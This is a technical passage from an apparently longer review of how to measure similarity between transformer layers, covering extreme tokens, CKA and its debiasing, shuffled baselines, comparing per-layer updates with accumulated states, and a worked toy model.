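In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12b, the extreme tokens made the layers look less alike. Excluding the first token lowered Llama's effective depth from 1.47 to 1.14, which widened its gap below the reference from 24% to 41%. Gemma was the only model above the reference by default, but every control put it well below, with a gap between 27% and 42%.

The edges of the block explain only part of this. Layers without the extreme values do differ sharply from layers with them. But if the first token dominated layers 2 to 31 of Llama equally, those layers would have a CKA of nearly 1 with one another. The effective depth would then be only 1.14, well short of 1.47, even if layers 1 and 32 were unrelated to all the rest. The first token's influence probably also changes between the edges. Its state keeps roughly the same length while other states grow,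 so its share of the average falls from layer to layer.

Scaling tokens to length 1 increased the gap in all eight models whose first token reaches at least ten times the typical length. In the three OLMo-2 models, where the first token never reaches three times the typical length, scaling changed the gap by no more than 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that long states cause the difference. The lengths of other tokens also matter, however. In Qwen3.5-27B, the first token reaches just 3.5 times the typical length, but scaling raised the gap from 31% to 44%.

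Removing the top component increased the gap in eight models and reduced it in the other eight, including all three OLMo-2 models. In the second group, the top component made the layers look more alike, but only by 1 to 8 percentage points. All sixteen models remained below the reference after scaling and after removal of the top component, so neither long states nor a single dominant direction can account for the similarity that remains beyond accumulation.

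The results for the second token are harder to interpret because this control both excludes the first token and replaces an average over a passage with a single state. The gap grew only in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. It shrank in the other thirteen models, and the six-layer Pythia-70M rose above the reference. Scaling also limits the first token's influence but caused no comparable drop in the gap, so the drop probably comes from using a single token.

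### What each control can wrongly remove

Leaving out the first token hides a step that the model depends on. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity became infinite. When they set the activations to their average values over 100 texts instead, perplexity on one test set stayed at 5.47. The activations therefore act as a constant that later layers use. A comparison without the first token loses little information about the text, but it can make the layer that writes this constant look unimportant.

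It can also miss extreme tokens elsewhere, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in some models, other tokens attract attention much as the first token does, but have different properties. Using only the second token also discards nearly all context. Llama's tokenizer puts a start marker before each text, so the second token's state can depend only on that marker and the first token of the text.

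Scaling every state to length 1 discards differences in length between ordinary tokens. Those differences matter little for the next layer, which receives a normalized copy anyway, but they matter more for how far later updates turn each state. Scaling also leaves a coordinate that is large in every token just as dominant. For example, the state (10, 3) becomes (0.96, 0.29), which still lies mostly along the first coordinate.

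Removing top components carries the greatest risk of discarding content, because every layer has a top component, even if nothing about it is extreme, and the number to remove is arbitrary. In the LLaMA-2 chat models, CKA dropped at layers where the top three components changed, and those layers also tended to matter most in later fine-tuning. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues tested this by putting the original layers back into fine-tuned models and measuring how much the loss increased. Deleting the top three components would remove the changes that identified these layers.

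A large component can also be real but matter little to the output. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the coordinates that dominate cosine in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, unlike removing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. A component's size is therefore a poor guide to whether to remove it. Looking at which inputs lie furthest along it is more informative, and is how Nguyen and colleagues found the blue and white backgrounds. For averaged texts, a component that closely follows text length or the norm of the first token's state is a better candidate for removal than one that separates texts by subject.

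## Comparing what each layer adds instead of the accumulated state

Similarity measurements that use centering or control for extreme tokens still compare states, and every state contains the one before it. Comparing the updates f_i instead of the states h_i avoids that overlap, and the formulas for cosine similarity and CKA stay the same.

Suppose a token's state is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), which gives (10, 1). The next layer could add (0, 1) again, which gives (10, 2), or add (0, −1), which restores (10, 0). Either way, the states before and after that second layer have a cosine of 0.995. But the two layers' updates have a cosine of 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Comparing states therefore shows whether later layers receive similar inputs, but we have to compare updates to see whether the layers write similar things.

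In an early study, *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map turns one layer's states into the next layer's almost perfectly, with a similarity above 0.99. But as Gahtan and colleagues summarize the study, the similarity was substantially lower without the carried state.

The addition explains much of the first result, because copying the old state is already a linear map. If an update is orthogonal to the old state and a tenth as long, copying alone reproduces 99% of the new state's squared length. Even if the layer computed its update in a highly nonlinear way, the two states would still look almost linearly related.

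### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng, Jones and Steinhardt compared layers' updates in seven families of language models. For each token, they computed the cosine between the updates from each pair of layers, then averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. If layers only added new content or reinforced old content, these averages should be zero or positive.

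In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of adjacent layers instead had an average cosine of about −0.2. Individual pairs typically ranged from −0.3 to −0.15, with some as low as −0.4. This cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It was also largely limited to direct neighbours, since updates of layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively correlated. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this cancellation.

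A cosine of −0.2 between two updates means that the second partly reverses the first. If both have the same length, the second removes a fifth of the first, and 96% of the second's squared length is orthogonal to the first. This reversal barely changes the similarity between states. If each update is 30% as long as the state entering the second layer, and the second update is orthogonal to everything in that state apart from the first update, changing the cosine between the updates from 0 to −0.2 lowers the cosine between the states before and after the second layer from 0.958 to 0.957.

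In Llama-3.1-8B, the value is about six standard deviations below the mean of the different-token baseline, well outside what chance would produce. The cosines between updates on the same token formed two groups, one around −0.2 and a smaller one around 0.1. Patrawala and colleagues count a pair of updates as a correction when its cosine is below −0.1, which is three standard deviations below the baseline mean.

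The effect develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent negative pattern after 5% of training. By 21%, or about 0.5 trillion tokens, the pattern had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers. OLMo 2 1B and 7B developed it in the same way. These measurements used a single PyTorch tutorial of about 500 tokens, although the researchers report that longer texts made little difference.

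Normalization is one possible explanation. It removes information about the state's length from a layer's input, so the layer might write too much and leave the next layer to correct it. But Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which also normalize what a layer writes, still show the effect strongly. The researchers suggest that dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, may have prevented the effect in GPT-2 and Phi, but they did not test this.

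The feed-forward parts do most of the cancelling. Their outputs tend to point against both the previous layer's feed-forward output and earlier attention outputs, whereas attention outputs tend to point the same way as one another. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured only a single direction, which separates true statements from false ones, and found a similar division. In most of the non-routed models, attention pushed further along the direction already present in the state, and the feed-forward part pushed against it. Phi-2 behaved the same way, so this opposition is probably not the same as the layer correction that the other Phi models lack.

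Some tokens have more corrections than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the layers, the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6, and the marker that opens the text had none. In long Wikipedia documents, each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers and punctuation, need more correction.

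However, the amount of context cannot be the whole explanation. "Jul" and "Today" are among the most corrected tokens, and each occurs exactly 100 times. They probably come from a fixed date line at the start of each of the 100 texts, where little context is available.

### How the next layer responds to the previous one

A negative cosine could arise without the second layer reacting to the first, for example if both respond to something earlier in the stream. To test whether the second layer reacts to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's update in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size and recorded the cosine between the original update and the next layer's update.

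In all layers where the correction is active, the cosine became more negative almost linearly as the update grew. When the update was removed entirely, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the removed update's direction, mostly in early layers, as if replacing what was missing. The correction began to weaken once the update was enlarged beyond about three times its normal size. The next layer's output therefore depends directly on the previous update.

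The response may not be specific to that update, though. If a layer's input changes by a small amount Δ, its output changes by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of the layer's partial derivatives. The layer opposes the change if Δ · JΔ is negative. This sign depends only on the symmetric part of J, which has a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer completely cancels a change in that direction, 0 means that it leaves the change alone, and a positive value means that it reinforces the change.

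About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so the layer opposes small changes in most directions, whatever caused them. A useful comparison would be to add a vector of the same length from a different layer and check whether the response is weaker.

The eigenvalues also show that the correction is selective. The researchers examined the 50 directions in which the previous update was largest, in 50 cases with a correction and 50 without. With a correction, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancelled some directions and strengthened others. Without one, they clustered around 0. These 50 directions contain only a little over 15% of the update's squared length, so the analysis leaves out most of the update.

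Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but the one that fits. They state that they have not tested this hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why the next layer should erase a feature so soon, when waiting would let more layers use it.

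### High CKA between updates

Gahtan and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result in the same year. They computed linear CKA between the updates of adjacent layers, averaged over the tokens of each passage, and found values between 0.60 and 0.85. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, for which Gahtan and colleagues found a CKA of 0.81.

| Model | Layers | CKA of adjacent updates | Effective depth of updates | State effective depth above correlated reference |
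|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.65 | 1.8 | 25% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.79 | 1.4 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.81 | 1.4 | 40% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 28% |

The fourth column applies the effective-depth formula to the updates. Updates are not running sums, so the limit of 2 for orthogonal updates does not apply, and unrelated updates should score close to the number of layers.

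A finite sample lowers that expectation, because unrelated random vectors with d coordinates have an expected CKA of about d / (n + d) over n passages. For Llama's 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 passages, this gives a CKA of 0.29 and an effective depth of 3.2 instead of 32. The measured CKA of 0.81 and effective depth of 1.4 are still far from chance, especially since real updates vary in fewer dimensions, which lowers the CKA expected by chance.

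Gahtan and colleagues then built another reference for the states. Like the previous one, it keeps the starting state and the sizes of the updates, but it also includes the measured average similarity between updates at each layer distance. In a simplified stack where all updates have the same length and every pair has a cosine of 0.8, the updates mostly add up in one direction. Layers 10 and 20 then have a state cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.71 for orthogonal updates.

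In Llama-3.1-8B, the reference with uncorrelated updates of the measured sizes has an effective depth of 2.5. Including the measured similarity between updates lowers this to about 1.06, while the model's actual effective depth is 1.47. In all sixteen models, the real states are less alike than the correlated reference predicts, with an effective depth 3% to 89% higher. This comparison is the paper's main evidence that correlated updates explain the excess similarity.

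The result shows that correlation between updates is enough to explain the similarity, but not how much of the similarity it causes. CKA is never negative and ignores direction, so a reference that treats a CKA of 0.8 as agreement between updates will make the states too similar if some updates point in different directions or cancel. This probably contributes to the overshoot.

### Can both results be right?

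CKA ignores sign, so it counts opposite updates as similar, but this is not enough to explain a CKA of 0.81. Suppose each update is −0.2 times the previous one plus unrelated content, and updates have the same covariance Σ in both layers. The cross-covariance is then −0.2Σ, and CKA squares the factor, which gives 0.04. A uniform reversal would need a factor of −0.9 to give 0.81.

The cancellation between neighbours also cannot explain the excess similarity of the states. If adjacent updates have a cosine of −0.2 and all other pairs are orthogonal, a 32-layer stack has an effective depth of 2.00, slightly above the 1.94 for fully orthogonal updates. The cancellation slows the growth of the running sum, which makes the states less alike.

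Neither study computed both measures on the same updates, so the rest of this explanation is inference. Updates in adjacent layers may arrange the inputs in the same way but use different directions. For example, a layer could repeat the previous layer's update but reverse the directions that hold 60% of its squared length and keep the other 40%. The average cosine would then be −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, while CKA would be exactly 1. The two clusters of eigenvalues make such a mixture of reversal and reinforcement plausible, but they describe the layer's response to small changes rather than its whole output.

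A few large components could also raise the CKA of updates, as they can for states, without much effect on the average cosine.

The other important difference is averaging. Patrawala and colleagues compared single tokens, while Gahtan and colleagues averaged over passages of up to 512 tokens. Suppose an update has a part common to the whole passage, with 5% of its squared length, and a part specific to each token, with the other 95%. Between adjacent layers, the passage parts have a cosine of 0.95 and the token-specific parts have a cosine of −0.26. If the token-specific parts are independent of one another, averaging 500 tokens nearly removes them:

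| | Single token | Average of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length common to the passage | 5% | 96% |
| Cosine between adjacent updates | −0.20 | 0.91 |
| CKA between adjacent updates | 0.04 | 0.82 |

In this example, the same updates produce both published values for Llama without any rotation. The layers correct each other on individual tokens but keep adding similar information about the passage. This would also explain why the updates make the averaged states more alike, since the information about the passage accumulates. The first token may also contribute, because it has no corrections in Llama and can strongly influence an average.

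Two measurements that take little compute would help separate these explanations. The first is CKA on single-token updates. If it is close to 0.04, averaging causes most of the disagreement. The second is the cosine between centered passage averages. A value near 0.9 would support the averaging explanation, while a value near −0.2 together with a high CKA would mean the layers use different directions.

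### Choosing between states and updates inside a model

The difference between states and updates also matters when a model learns how much to read from each earlier layer. In Attention Residuals, each part of a layer receives a weighted average of earlier vectors, with learned weights that add up to 1. The weight on an earlier layer's vector s_i depends on the score w · norm(s_i), where w is learned. Nearly identical vectors get nearly identical scores, so their weights are nearly equal.

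In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) replaced the accumulated states with each layer's update or with the total change over a block of layers. In the deep layers of a 28-layer model, the largest weight was about 0.2 with states and about 0.6 with updates. They describe the weights over states as nearly uniform, but equal weights over 28 vectors would be about 0.036 each, so the model was still somewhat selective.

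The update version also predicted text better. At 7.6 billion parameters, its validation perplexity was 16.0, compared with 17.4 for an ordinary transformer and 18.6 for the state version. At 220 million parameters, both versions improved on the ordinary transformer.

However, the two versions differ in more than the vectors they average. The state version replaces the residual stream with the weighted average and periodically restarts the running sum, while the update version keeps the stream and adds the weighted average to it. Either change could account for the better predictions, and Luo and colleagues attribute part of the state version's losses to the restarts.

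Their state version is also a reimplementation, and in its printed pseudocode the running sum restarts at every block boundary. With one layer per block, as in the 28-layer comparison, each stored vector would be the output of a single layer instead of an accumulated state. If the code they ran works this way, accumulation cannot be why the state version's weights were less selective.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, made a cleaner comparison. Without changing a trained model's weights, they fed information from a later layer back to an earlier one. They tried the later state, the earlier state and the difference between the two, which is the sum of all updates in between. Within each model, they kept the layers, strength and schedule the same. The table gives perplexity on web text, where lower is better.

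| Model | No feedback | Earlier state | Later state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 30.8 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 29.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.7 | 23.9 | 22.8 | 21.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 43.0 | 43.5 | 41.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.6 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

The difference between the later and earlier states worked best in all four models, and feeding back the earlier state did not help. This supports the idea that the useful part of the later state is what the layers have added since the earlier one. But Ye and colleagues scaled all three vectors to the same length, which gives the difference an advantage. If the two states have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, the difference carries about 1.6 times as much new content as the later state at the same strength. Feeding back the later state at a higher strength might close part of the gap.

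### Where update similarity can mislead

Updates can have a shared mean, as states do. The different-token baseline shows almost no effect from this mean in Llama-3.1-8B, but that result covers only layers 4 to 19 and may not hold for other layers or models.

Updates also vary mainly within part of the space. In the layers of Llama where corrections are most frequent, 500 to 800 components out of 4,096 account for 80% of the variance. This makes large cosines more common by chance. The baseline cosines have a standard deviation of 0.033, which is what random vectors with about 940 coordinates would produce, so a threshold based on 4,096 random coordinates would be too lenient.

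Cosine also discards the size of the updates. At a cosine of −0.2, the next update removes 2% of the previous one if it is a tenth as long, and 40% if it is twice as long. Dividing f_l · f_(l+1) by ‖f_l‖² measures cancellation better because it gives the removed share directly, as a negative number. Two late layers can also write in nearly the same direction but barely affect the state if their updates are tiny.

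Comparing an update with a state that already contains it creates a different problem. Even an update orthogonal to the old state has a positive cosine with the new one, equal to the update's length divided by the new state's length. Vicidomini encountered a version of this problem in Llama-3.2-3B, where a feed-forward part appeared to push towards the true side of a direction fitted to the state after it, with an effect size of 0.49. When Vicidomini fitted the direction to the state just before that part, the effect size became −1.43.

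Finally, subtracting two large states to get a small update can lose the update to rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Between 64 and 128, its numbers are 0.5 apart, so 100 and 100.2 are both stored as 100 and their difference becomes 0. Near 2,600, the size of the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, the spacing is 16, which is far larger than a typical activation.

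These errors can also make a layer appear to correct the previous layer's update. An error in h_l enters f_l = h_l − h_(l-1) with a plus sign and f_(l+1) = h_(l+1) − h_l with a minus sign. If the differences contained only independent errors of equal size, adjacent updates would have a cosine of −0.5 and all other pairs would have a cosine of 0.

Rounding is unlikely to explain the published value of −0.2, because the error in each state would have to be about 58% as long as the real update. In bfloat16, the error is usually less than 0.2% of the state's length, while the average update in Llama-3.1-8B is 37% of that length. Rounding also can't produce the high CKA values, because rounding errors alone would give only 0.25. Very small updates and tokens with massive activations are more vulnerable to rounding.

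It is safer to record the attention and feed-forward outputs directly, where the model adds them to the stream. Vicidomini did this in 32-bit precision and checked that the two outputs add up to the change in the state. The typical error was about one part in ten million, but the check failed in lower precision because of the subtraction used to compute that change.

It also matters where the outputs are recorded. Gemma 2 normalizes each attention and feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, so the raw output is not the update. Vicidomini found a median error of 94% when recording the raw outputs, and less than one part in ten million when recording them after the normalization.

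## Centering, normalization and update similarity compared on one example

The measures are easier to compare in a toy model, where each has a known value and we can see exactly what each correction removes.

### The toy model

Let a token's state after layer l be

h_l = c + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_l

The vector c is the same for every token and has squared length 9. Each layer adds an update of length 1 that varies from token to token and averages to zero over the dataset. Each state has 100 coordinates, and the updates vary equally in all of them. The updates are uncorrelated with each other, so every layer adds the same amount of new content without repeating or canceling another layer's update.

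If we ignore small chance overlaps between the vectors, the squared length of h_l is 9 + l. The table compares layers i and j, with i < j.

| Measure | Formula | Layers 4 and 5 | Layers 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine, same token | √((9 + i) / (9 + j)) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Raw cosine, different tokens | 9 / √((9 + i)(9 + j)) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Centered cosine | √(i/j) | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Linear CKA | i/j | 0.80 | 0.11 |
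| Cosine between updates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The similarity between layers 1 and 9 ranges from 0 to 0.75, depending on the measure. Most of the 0.75 comes from c, since two unrelated tokens score 0.67. Centering removes c but not the update from layer 1, which both states contain. Comparing updates removes c and that update. With a 95% cut-off, layer 5 would count as idle under raw cosine but not under centered cosine.

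For layers 1 and 9, subtracting the different-token cosine from the same-token cosine gives 0.07, while centering gives 0.33. The results differ because the subtraction removes c from the dot product but not from the lengths in the denominator.

Scaling each state to length 1 changes none of these values. Raw cosine never depends on length, and the centered cosine and CKA don't change here because all states in a layer have the same length.

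### Adding an extreme token

If one token in a hundred also has an extra vector of length 22.5, the same in every layer and at right angles to c, the variance along that vector's direction increases by 0.01 × 0.99 × 22.5², or about 5. The updates contribute only 0.01 per direction in layer 1 and 0.09 in layer 9.

CKA depends on the squared covariances. For layer 1 they add up to 99 × 0.01² + 5.01² = 25.1, and for layer 9 to 99 × 0.09² + 5.09² = 26.7. The covariance between the two layers is the same as the covariance within layer 1, because layer 1's content is all they share. This gives

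CKA = 25.1 / √(25.1 × 26.7) = 0.97

The CKA between layers 1 and 9 rises from 0.11 to 0.97, even though 99% of the tokens are unchanged and the extra direction accounts for only 36% of the variance in layer 9. The next table shows how other measures and controls change.

| Measure or control, layers 1 and 9 | Value with the extreme tokens |
|---|---|
| Raw cosine, averaged over tokens | 0.75 |
| Centered cosine, averaged over tokens | 0.35 |
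| Cosine between updates | 0 |
| CKA, no control | 0.97 |
| CKA without the extreme tokens | 0.11 |
| CKA without each layer's top component | 0.11 |
| CKA after scaling each state to length 1 | 0.27 |
| CKA after standardizing coordinates, extra vector along one coordinate | 0.12 |
| CKA after standardizing coordinates, extra vector spread evenly over all | 0.97 |

Leaving out the tokens or removing the top component restores the original value. Scaling restores it only partly, because the extreme states become as long as the others but still point in a different direction, and that difference is still the largest component in both layers. Standardization works only if the extra vector lies along one or a few coordinates. If the vector is spread evenly across coordinates, they all have the same standard deviation, and dividing by it changes nothing.

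The averaged cosines are robust because each token counts equally. If we instead average the dot products and squared lengths over all tokens before dividing, the centered cosine rises to 0.65.

The extra vector can also lower CKA, for example at the edges of a block. If layer 2 adds it, the CKA between layers 1 and 9 falls from 0.11 to 0.02.

Comparing updates can run into the same problem. Suppose layer 1 writes the extra vector and layer 9 cancels it. For ordinary tokens the two updates are still unrelated, and the average cosine is −0.01. But the CKA between the updates is almost 1, because the same few tokens stand out in both and CKA ignores the sign.

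### Similarity by chance

The values so far assume unlimited data. On a finite sample, the bias that gives unrelated data a positive CKA also inflates the scores of layers that really are similar. The table gives approximate expected values for the toy model without the extreme tokens.

| Number of inputs | Unrelated data | Layers 1 and 9 | Layers 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
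| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

In this model, the measured CKA is the true value plus the chance value times the remaining distance to 1. With 100 inputs, the chance value is 0.50, so a true CKA of 0.11 is measured as 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.50 = 0.56. This is close to the 0.50 that two unrelated sets of representations would score.

The bias comes from comparing each input with itself. These comparisons are on the diagonals of the two tables of dot products, which contain the squared lengths of the states and are positive whatever the layers compute. When the states have many coordinates and there are few inputs, the diagonals dominate, and any two tables look alike.

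*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* demonstrates the effect with two random matrices of 1,024 rows each. One had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. An approximation quoted in the paper gives a CKA of about 0.07 when the second matrix has 10 columns and 0.71 when it has 250,000. The paper also compares image networks with brain recordings. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for one kind of scan and not at all for the other.

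Debiased CKA removes the diagonal. Let K and L be the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, ΣK and ΣL the totals of their entries, and k_i and l_i the totals of row i. For n inputs, the numerator of CKA becomes

H(K, L) = [ Σ K_ij L_ij + (ΣK)(ΣL) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ k_i l_i / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The last two terms inside the brackets correct for the mean. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). It can be slightly negative, and it was close to zero for the random matrices and the shuffled recordings.

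*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which tests whether one language model derives from another, also finds that debiasing removes most of the similarity between unrelated random representations. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main measure for the same reason.

Debiased CKA is still biased, because dividing its unbiased numerator by a square root of other estimates introduces a new bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They instead study a squared distance between the two tables, which has an unbiased estimator.

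However, that distance still depends on the length of the states. In the toy model it is proportional to j² − i², so it is almost six times as large between layers 8 and 9 as between layers 1 and 2. Anyone using it to compare layers would again have to account for norm growth.

A different bias arises when researchers record only some of the coordinates. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is then too low, especially when the data vary in many directions. This matters for brain recordings, which reach only a small fraction of the neurons, but rarely for transformers, where we can save every coordinate.

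Chance similarity does not explain the high CKA between layers in the sixteen language models. Gahtan and colleagues used more passages than coordinates for every model, and debiased CKA gave nearly the same average similarity at each layer distance as CKA without debiasing.

### Shuffled inputs and what sets the chance level

Another way to find the chance level is to shuffle the inputs of one layer, recompute the similarity, and repeat this many times. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a corrected score that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

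1. Compute the similarity s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one representation and recompute the similarity, at least 200 times.
3. Take the 95th percentile of all these scores, including s, as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

The results for CKA closely match debiased CKA. In the toy model, using the average shuffled score instead of the 95th percentile would recover the true values in the table.

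When many tokens come from the same text, shuffling them individually gives too low a baseline because it also breaks up the similarity within texts. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. Shuffling whole texts keeps related tokens together. Shuffling tokens within their own text tests only whether the layers match on individual tokens beyond what they share about the text.

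Researchers disagree about what sets the chance level. The dispute concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable networks come to represent the world in the same way, even if some are trained on images and others on text. Gröger and colleagues argue that width (the number of coordinates) inflates CKA, and that the inflation grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. They also point out that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score found by chance.

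Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, derive the average over all shuffles exactly:

average shuffled CKA = √(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

P is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of a layer's components. It measures how many directions the data effectively vary along. For debiased CKA, the average is zero and the standard deviation with 1,000 inputs is 0.0014.

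The two accounts agree when all coordinates vary equally, the case Gröger and colleagues derive. Otherwise the participation ratio is the better guide. Adding the extreme tokens to the toy model leaves the width at 100 but reduces the participation ratio from 100 to 1.4 in layer 1 and to 7.3 in layer 9. With 1,000 inputs, the average shuffled CKA falls from 0.09 to 0.003 while the measured CKA rises to 0.97, so a shuffled baseline would make the misleading score look more convincing.

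Gröger and colleagues also tested vision models on the same 1,024 images and found a correlation of 0.88 between total width and the threshold τ. The correlation does not settle the question, because wider models may also use more directions.

The disagreement affects the conclusion about convergence. Gröger and colleagues took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers for each of 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between this score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For a measure of whether the models agree on each input's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

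Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove the trend. The layer pair with the largest chance level sets the threshold for the highest score, even if a different pair has that score. Calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they compared models at a fixed depth, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families.

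This is good evidence that the choice of procedure matters, but it does not establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends for debiased CKA by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. These figures are not directly comparable, because one study correlated scores with size within each family and the other correlated them with capability across families.

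Layers of a single model use different numbers of directions, so the chance level varies between cells of the heatmap, and a single threshold for the whole matrix would be wrong. Debiased CKA avoids this problem.

### Accumulation needs its own reference

Neither debiasing nor shuffling removes the similarity that comes from adding to a running sum. In the toy model, layers 4 and 5 have a debiased CKA of 0.80, and with 1,000 inputs the shuffled average is 0.09. The similarity is far above chance, but it comes entirely from the four updates the two states share.

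Shuffling breaks the pairing between a token's states in layers 4 and 5, so their shared updates no longer match and the baseline contains no accumulation. The baseline shows how similar two unrelated layers would look, but layers of one residual stream are always related. The relevant comparison is with i/j, which is also 0.80, so the layers are no more similar than accumulation alone would make them.

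The formula i/j assumes equal updates, which trained models don't have. A closer reference would shuffle the updates instead of the states:

1. Record the starting state and every layer's update for each input.
2. Reassign each layer's updates to the inputs at random, with a different shuffle for each layer.
3. Add the reassigned updates to the starting states, layer by layer.
4. Measure the similarity between layers of these artificial states, using the same method as for the real ones.

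This keeps the mean, size and main directions of every update but removes the correlation between layers. In the toy model, it reproduces the true values for raw cosine, centered cosine and CKA. If real layers are more alike than the artificial ones, their updates must be correlated. Gahtan and colleagues' size-matched reference works on the same principle but keeps only the size of each layer's updates.

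The reference works less well when a layer cancels an extreme vector that an earlier layer wrote. Shuffling puts the vector and its cancellation on different tokens, so neither disappears. It is best to leave out tokens with such vectors before building the reference.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Layers can also look alike because they preserve similarities already in the data. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Two copies with large random changes to their weights had a CKA of 0.99. A pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on other images had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should have more in common.

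Their deconfounded CKA removes the part of each layer's table that the inputs predict. They compute the table of dot products between the inputs themselves, K_0, and fit each layer's table K as a multiple of it:

K = αK_0 + remainder

They then set any negative eigenvalues of each remainder to zero and computed CKA between the remainders. This lowered the score to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, reversing their order.

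The illustration used only 20 images, so chance similarity may have contributed to the original 0.99. In a larger, more convincing test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and checked whether these pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all 50 pairs passed with deconfounded CKA, while none or 28% passed with ordinary CKA, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% passed with either measure.

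The token embeddings serve as the inputs in a residual stream. In the toy model, tokens do not differ before layer 1, so deconfounding would change nothing, and layers 4 and 5 would still score 0.80. A modified version gives each token a different embedding of squared length 20, spread evenly over the coordinates. For this version, the table compares deconfounding with subtracting the embedding from each state.

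| CKA | Layers 4 and 5 | Layers 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| With embeddings | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| After deconfounding | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| After subtracting the embeddings | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Deconfounding removes only part of the embeddings' effect. The dot product of two tokens' states is the sum of the dot product of their embeddings, the dot product of their updates, and the mixed products of each token's embedding with the other's updates. Regression on the input table removes the embedding product but leaves the mixed products.

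Cui and colleagues had to work with tables because separate networks do not share coordinates. Since the layers of one residual stream share coordinates, subtracting the embedding is simpler and more complete. The accumulated updates remain after the subtraction, including any input content that the layers copied into them, so the result must also be compared with an accumulation reference.

### Matching the measure to the question

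The table lists a suitable comparison for each question about two layers of the same model.

| Question | Compare | Correction | Baseline | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the layers turn each token's state? | Full states, by cosine | None | Running sum that includes the shared mean | Changes in length; changes to single tokens if the mean is large |
| How much did the differences between tokens change? | Centered states, by cosine | Subtract each layer's mean | Running sum of centered updates | Anything a layer adds equally to all tokens |
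| Do the layers arrange the inputs in the same way? | Centered states, by CKA | Debias; control for extreme tokens | Shuffled inputs for chance, running sum for accumulation | Rotations and small components |
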